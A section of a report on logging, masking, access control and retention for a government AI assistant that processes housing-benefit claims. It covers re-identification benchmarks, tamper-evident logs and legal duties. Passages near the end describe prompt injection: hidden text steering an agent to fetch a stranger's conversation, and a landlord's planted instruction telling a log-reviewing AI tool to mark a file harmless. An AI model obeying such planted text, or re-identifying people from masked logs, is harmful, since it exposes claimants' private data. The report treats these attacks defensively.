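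In scanned documents, text recognition errors can also cause masking to fail. A tool that misreads a smudged surname may not recognise it as a name, leaving it visible in the stored image. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tests detectors on 500 document images containing 11,954 pieces of personal data, and counts a page as unsafe if a detector misses even one. *RedactionBench* (2026) uses 200 realistic documents. Its best systems, large models with access to tools, reached an average score of 0.71.

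Counting whole pages or conversations makes good detectors look much worse. Suppose a detector finds each identifier with probability *d*, and a conversation contains *k* identifiers. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − *d*ᵏ

If a masking tool detects 98% of identifiers and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of four identifiers is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The images in LeakageBench contain about 24 pieces of personal data each, which may be closer to the number in a tenancy agreement.

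| Share of identifiers found | 4 identifiers | 24 identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2% | 11% |
| 98% | 8% | 38% |
| 90% | 34% | 92% |
| 60% | 87% | Almost 100% |

In practice, misses tend to cluster. A detector that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears. Leftover identifiers would therefore be concentrated in fewer conversations than the formula predicts, and the people affected would often have uncommon names.

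The agency can raise *d* by using what it already knows. The portal has Ana's name, address and account number in her profile, so ordinary code can search her messages for those exact values before a detector looks for the rest. The detector then has to find mainly misspellings of her details and other people's details, such as her landlord's. Agencies should also expect the filter to mask too much at times. If it removes the rent figure or a date, an investigator may be unable to tell what went wrong.

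### Identifying people from masked text

Even if a detector finds every name and number, the remaining text may still identify a person. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from such text. They generated 822 interviews about work from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed names and other direct identifiers, and told models to identify the speakers. Most of the models could search the web up to ten times per interview. The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people.

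Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 model configurations had already solved. The figures are averages across the 12:

| Defence | Interviews identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of identifiers | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and organisations with Presidio | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then rewording the text | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a model had learned to recognise as identifying | 35.1% |
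| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34.2% |

After the standard masking, at least one configuration could still identify the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. Inserting false details worked best, but it would make a log useless as evidence. Some models also detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

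These percentages would overstate the risk for most benefit applicants. Everyone in the study had a public presence online, whereas Ana has probably never published anything about her tenancy. The sample of 143 also excluded interviews that every model had failed on. Wen and Li also searched for the people behind 1,250 real anonymised interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks, but they could not confirm them.

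Someone who steals conversation logs may know things about a claimant that a search engine doesn't. A neighbour or former partner could recognise her from a separation in March and a flat above a bakery. Wen and Li also cite an estimate from 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population, and a housing claim may contain all three. Logs should therefore keep at most a year of birth and a broad area, and leave the exact values in the claim itself.

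### How long to keep logs

The same masked text becomes easier to identify as models improve. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 26.6% of the 143 interviews after the standard masking. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting. This comparison exaggerates the speed of the change because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new. Still, an agency cannot strengthen the masking on a stolen copy, so it can only limit how much data there is to steal.

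Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day, and 7.8% of them still contain an identifier after masking. With a 90-day retention limit, a thief who copied the whole log would get 900,000 conversations, about 70,000 of them with an identifier. With a two-year limit, the thief would get 7.3 million conversations, about 570,000 of them with an identifier.

The agency can keep different records for different lengths of time. These periods are only examples, and the law on appeals or public records may require longer ones:

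| Record | Example period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and model outputs, masked | 90 days | Ana should notice within that time if her rent money hasn't arrived |
| Extracted text | 7 days | Staff can extract it again from the stored file |
| Tool calls, with pseudonyms | Until the deadline for appeals passes | They show how each answer got into the form |
| Agreement, approved application, hash and signature | As long as the claim record | They are the evidence for the decision |
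| Security records without conversation text | One year | Breaches can go unnoticed for months |

The last period reflects Dragos's findings. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and the provider learned of it only from the researchers. An agency that deleted its security records after 30 days would have had little chance of tracing such an intrusion. The log should also record which version of the extraction tool the service used, because staff need it to extract the same text again.

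A deletion date works only if it applies to every copy, including backups and copies held by the model supplier. It also needs exceptions. If Ana appeals on day 80, the agency has to pause the deletion of her conversation without delaying anyone else's. It should resume the deletion when her appeal ends, because a temporary exception that nobody reviews can keep her messages for years.

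## Controlling and recording who reads the logs

Masking and deletion dates reduce what the logs contain, but some staff still have to read them and could misuse that access. The agency has to decide who can open which entries and record who opened them in a separate access log.

### Misuse by people with permission

Police databases provide some of the few counts of staff misuse of records. Gurman and Tucker of the Associated Press, in *Across US, police officers abuse confidential databases* (2016), collected disciplinary records from state agencies and large police departments. Between 2013 and 2015, staff who misused databases lost their jobs, resigned or were suspended more than 325 times. Employers gave reprimands or lighter penalties in more than 250 other cases. Officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours and journalists.

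Those figures include only misuse that someone noticed and punished. In 2013 Minnesota's legislative auditor examined search patterns and estimated that more than half of the officers who used driver's licence records might have searched improperly. The auditor could not prove a motive for each search, but the result suggests that much of the misuse is missing from disciplinary counts.

Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the US tax authority, stole the tax information of thousands of wealthy Americans and received a five-year prison sentence in January 2024. According to the Justice Department, he ran broad searches to conceal what he was looking for and avoided the controls on large downloads by sending the data to a private website. Checking only whether his job allowed him to search would not have stopped him, because it did.

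### What each role may see

Under role-based access control, the agency attaches permissions to jobs and then gives each member of staff a job. Someone who changes jobs loses the old permissions in one step. For Ana's claim, the roles could look like this:

| Role | May see | May not see |
|---|---|---|
| Support worker | The step where the form failed and the error message | Her agreement, bank details and conversation |
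| Caseworker | The approved application and the evidence for it | Security records |
| Security analyst | Tool calls and failed requests, with pseudonyms | Names and full account numbers |
| Model developer | A sample of masked conversations without claim numbers | The live logs |
| Auditor | The access log and a sample of the entries that staff opened | Anything outside the audit |
| Outside supplier | Entries that an official selects for one incident | Everything else |
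| Ana | Her conversation, her application and a list of who has read them | Details that would expose another person or an active investigation |

Only the software that writes the logs can add entries, and no role in the table can change one.

Developers' access is the hardest to limit, because they find faults by reading conversations. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the systematic review of conversation logs as central to improving the chatbot. Reviewing a sample can be enough. In a web pilot that received 23,838 questions, staff scored 419 conversations and analysed 29 in detail, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

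The rule in the supplier's row has a precedent at the UK's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA). According to DVLA's *Contact Centre Chatbot service*, the company that runs its contact centre software gets permission-based access to data only to investigate and resolve incidents.

### When a role is too broad

The role in the table would let a caseworker open every claim, not just Ana's. In an agency with 400 caseworkers and 200,000 claims, one dishonest caseworker could read all 200,000. If the software also requires the claim to be on the caseworker's own list of 500, that person can read only 0.25% of the claims.

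Rules on purpose and time narrow access further. The software could let user *u* open field *f* of claim *c* for purpose *p* at time *t* only if all of these are true:

- the role of *u* includes *f*
- *c* is assigned to *u*
- *p* is a permitted purpose for *f*
- *t* falls within the assignment, which might end 30 days after the decision

A caseworker checking Ana's rent could then open her agreement but not her conversation, which the agency might reserve for complaints and appeals.

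Software can't verify that a stated purpose is true. A caseworker who is curious about a neighbour can choose "complaint" from a menu. Requiring the number of an open complaint makes a false purpose harder to enter and easier to detect later.

Assignment rules also stop other staff from helping Ana when she phones while her caseworker is on holiday. The portal could show her a one-time code to read out, which would give the staff member on the phone access to her claim for 20 minutes. The code must work only from a staff account, so that a scam caller who asks for it can't use it.

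A government can also widen the permitted purposes by order. A March 2025 order, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), directs US agency heads to give federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. It covers sharing and combining records between agencies, "consistent with applicable privacy protections". The Conference Board's *Sharing Federal Data Across Agencies Raises Privacy and Oversight Concerns* reports that officials from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group, had sought access to systems at the Treasury, the tax authority and the Social Security Administration, and that some requests were refused.

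"Fraud" is too broad a purpose to limit who reads the logs, since any claim could be fraudulent. An agency that has to give access to officials investigating fraud can still show them pseudonymised entries first, which are enough to reveal the same account in many claims, and require them to request each name.

### Unmasking one entry

Suppose a security analyst finds the code A-e09b in 40 claims that used the same letting agency's template. She needs the full account number to ask the bank to freeze the money. The request could go like this:

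1. She selects that one field and enters the number of her open case and her reason.
2. The software checks that the case is hers and that her role may ask for this field.
3. A second person, from a team that doesn't report to her manager, reads the reason and approves or refuses. The approver does not see the account number.
4. The key store, which holds the link between codes and real values, writes the release to the access log. Only then does it show her the number, for 30 minutes and without a download button.
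5. The software notifies the agency's data protection officer at once. It also notifies Ana, unless an early notice would warn a suspect.
6. Within a month, a reviewer from neither team checks whether the analyst did contact the bank.

The second approver is the weakest part, because people who approve many requests stop reading them, as users of AI agents do with permission prompts. The agency can track how often each approver refuses, and occasionally send a test request with a poor reason. The time limit stops the analyst from coming back to the account number next week, but it doesn't help if she photographs her screen. Even then, the photograph would contain one account number instead of 200,000.

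### Emergency access

At two in the morning, Ana types into the chat that someone is breaking into her flat. The night worker needs her address immediately, but the second person who must approve access to it is asleep.

The agency needs emergency access, which engineers call "break glass" after the covers on fire alarms. The worker states a reason and gets access to one claim for one hour without approval. The software alerts a duty manager when the worker opens the claim, and someone else reviews the case the next working day. Security staff need similar access during an attack. It should use separate hardware keys, since the attack may have disabled the normal sign-in service.

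Staff will use the emergency route for ordinary work if the ordinary route is slow. If an agency's emergency requests rise from 3 a month to 60, its ordinary approval process probably takes too long.

### When an AI system reads the logs

Ana's agent needs only her current conversation from the logs. Developers may want to let it search old entries so that it can use information from her last visit. If they do, the log system has to check that each entry's owner matches the "sub" field in the agent's token. Otherwise, hidden text in a document could make the agent fetch a stranger's conversation. The agent should also have no tool that writes or deletes log entries. The software around the model records its actions, so a manipulated agent cannot hide them.

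An AI tool that analyses logs for security staff is more exposed. The logs contain the landlord's hidden paragraph word for word, and he could have added an instruction for any system reviewing the file to classify it as harmless. The tool would read that instruction while it had access to thousands of people's data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's advice never to give an agent broad access to sensitive data is therefore especially important here.

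The agency can limit the tool to masked log entries, block its outside connections, and let it raise alerts but never close them. Government Digital Service uses automated monitoring in roughly this way in GOV.UK Chat, flagging possible problems for human review. The tool should also have the same permissions as the person using it. Otherwise, an analyst who isn't allowed to see names can get them by asking the tool, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

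### Logs that reveal tampering

An access log is of little use if the person it incriminates can edit it. A tamper-evident log links its entries, so that each contains a hash of the one before. For entry *e*ₙ, the software computes

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*e*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁)

Three entries about Ana's claim might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
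|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:35, agent enters account A-e09b, source upload-2 | 0000 | 5d1c |
| 2 | 14:10, caseworker-112 opens claim HB-3071 | 5d1c | e872 |
| 3 | 14:12, caseworker-112 unmasks A-e09b | e872 | 09af |

Suppose someone changes the source in entry 1 from "upload-2" to "applicant", so that Ana appears to have given the account herself. The hash of entry 1 becomes c330, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 5d1c. If they correct entry 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the value in entry 3.

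An administrator who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash in seconds, leaving a consistent chain. To catch this, the log system regularly signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries, the latest hash and the time, and sends it to an organisation the administrator doesn't control, such as the national audit office. The rewritten chain no longer ends in 09af, the hash in the checkpoint, so it fails the comparison. The checkpoint includes the number of entries because someone could also remove the last few and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

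Someone can still change any entry made since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, caseworker-112 and a cooperating administrator would have until 15:00 to remove entry 3, so the system should create a checkpoint after every unmasking. Checkpoints can't restore altered entries, so the agency also needs a full copy stored elsewhere. That copy needs its own access rules because it doubles the number of places from which the data can leak.

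An auditor has to go through every entry to check a simple hash chain. Arranging the hashes as a tree lets the auditor confirm one entry among a million with about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), without reading anyone else's entries.

Hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a database administrator copies Ana's conversation directly from storage at 14:11, the log contains no entry for it, and entries 1 to 3 still match. The key store can close part of this gap by releasing a value only after the log confirms that it has saved the entry. The agency can also compare independent counts. If the key store released 41 values on Tuesday but the access log has 40 entries, the agency should investigate. Invented claims also help, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them.

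An entry can also be false when it is written. If caseworker-112 lets a colleague use her computer, the entry will name her instead of the colleague, and the chain will preserve that error.

### Estonia's record of who has looked

Auditors can check only a small share of reads and may not recognise a suspicious one. Ana might recognise one, because she knows which offices have a reason to look at her file.

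In Estonia, someone who signs in to the state portal can open a data tracker that lists which public bodies have used their data, when and for what purpose. If Ana lived there and saw that an office in a town where she had never lived had opened her record, she could ask that office why.

The tracker covers only registers that have joined it, and the state can withhold some uses, such as those in criminal investigations, so an empty list doesn't prove that nobody looked. The tracker generally names the institution and not the official. This protects officials from harassment, but it also means Ana can't tell whether the official was her former partner. She therefore needs to be able to ask an auditor to check whether a particular person appears in the access log.

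### Legal duties on logs and their readers

The main rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union cover different parts of the problem:

| Rules | Main duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum M-21-31 (2021) | Federal agencies keep security logs for investigating attacks | 12 months in searchable storage and 18 in an archive |
| US Privacy Act (1974) | Agencies record disclosures outside the agency | Five years or the life of the record, whichever is longer |
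| EU and UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations protect personal data, limit its use to stated purposes and can demonstrate that they do | No longer than the purpose requires |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk systems record events automatically | At least six months, unless other law sets a different period |

The US Government Accountability Office found that only three of 23 agencies had met the memorandum's full logging standard by the August 2023 deadline.

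The Privacy Act allows an agency's staff to see a record only if they need it for their duties. It also requires agencies to keep a list of disclosures and show it to people on request, but that list doesn't have to include reads by the agency's own staff. If a caseworker in the housing office looked up Ana's record out of curiosity, the list Ana could demand under the Act would not include the lookup.

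In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. They cannot normally get the employees' names unless they need them to exercise their rights, and the court also weighed the employees' own privacy. An EU agency will therefore struggle to answer such requests unless its access log records a purpose for each read. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

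The AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. An agent that only copies Ana's rent into a form may fall outside that category, because the Act exempts some narrow and preparatory tasks, but a model that assesses her claim would normally be high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems, so an agency has to check the amended text before it relies on either date. The original Act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. An agency has little reason to delay logging until the duties apply, because it can't reconstruct the logs of a disputed claim afterwards.

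The Privacy Act also requires agencies to publish a notice when they create or change a system of records, meaning files they search by a person's name or number. The US Postal Service cited this requirement when it revised two of its systems. Ana can learn from such a notice that the records exist, but not who has opened hers.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

If Ana asks a British or EU agency to erase her data, the agency can keep what it needs for a legal duty, a public task or a legal claim, but that doesn't justify keeping everything. Her message about separating from her partner doesn't help explain how the account ending 7730 got into the form, so the agency could delete the message and keep the tool call from 10:35, but only if it stored the two separately.

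Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the links, but the software can avoid this by encrypting each entry before it computes the hash. The agency can then destroy the key to make the entry unreadable, and the hash will still match. The access log needs to last longer than the data it concerns, since someone may discover a leak after the agency has deleted the original. Its entries should contain only codes and purposes.

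US agencies also have to follow the Federal Records Act, which forbids them to destroy federal records without an approved schedule. The National Archives released its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* in late August 2026, as Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Under this guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. Prompts and outputs probably become records once an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business, as do audit trails it uses in investigations.

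Ana could lose her evidence because of two parts of the guidance. First, an agency has not necessarily "received" text that a platform such as ChatGPT merely retains, so an agency that leaves the tool calls with its supplier may have no record of them. Second, agencies may destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next version. An agency might treat Ana's draft as intermediary after she approves the form, although only the draft's history shows where the wrong account came from. But the guidance also requires record policies to protect the legal and financial rights of the people affected, which is a strong argument for keeping that history until Ana's time to appeal has passed.

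Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, objected that agencies which create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The guidance mostly concerns employees who use AI to research, summarise and draft, and it lets them treat a history kept purely for convenience as a personal file. A caseworker might ask a chatbot to summarise Ana's claim and then refuse the claim. The summary influenced the decision, so it should be a record under the guidance's test, but the agency can't preserve it if it was never saved. Software that automatically saves every prompt about a live claim would be safer than relying on the caseworker to recognise a record.

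### What government assistants publish about their logs

*GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers a test with up to 2,000 users in October 2025. The table compares this record and the chatbot's privacy notice with the America.gov notice that FedScoop quoted when the site launched.

| | GOV.UK Chat | America.gov |
|---|---|---|
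| What the service keeps | Questions, answers and details of the model's responses | Possibly responses, under a hash of the prompt |
| For how long | 12 months | Up to two hours |
| Who can read it | AI team members with permission | Not in the quoted notice |
| Whether it records their access | Yes, in the administration system | Not in the quoted notice |
| What the model's developer gets | Nothing | AI providers do not retain prompts or responses |

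GOV.UK Chat has the longer retention period and the clearer account of who reads the data. It rejects questions that contain an email address, phone number or payment card number, and stores only the questions it accepts. The team also analyses questions and answers in Google's BigQuery, a separate system. DSIT describes access logging only for the administration system, so the record doesn't show whether anyone would notice an employee reading BigQuery data out of curiosity.

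The chatbot's users could easily misunderstand what deletion does. They can clear their conversation history from their phones, but the conversations stay on the servers for 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*. The service also groups each person's conversations under a code linked to their One Login account, and can share data under a court order or to prevent fraud. If someone writes about a violent partner, clearing her history keeps him from finding the conversation on her phone, but he could still read it if he works on the team that reads the logs.

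According to *Privacy Program*, the export chatbot on the US government site Trade.gov does not collect information about its users and asks them not to enter personal data. USAi, a trial service for federal employees and contractors, generally requires "user contact" and "interaction" information, according to the General Services Administration's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*.

America.gov's notice also states that the site may use a visitor's approximate location and advises people to share only what they need to. Dille reported that people will reach first-time passport applications through the site. The advice can't apply to these applications in the same way as to a question about where to renew a passport, because applicants must provide proof of identity. They therefore need a separate notice of how long the State Department keeps their records and which officials can open them.
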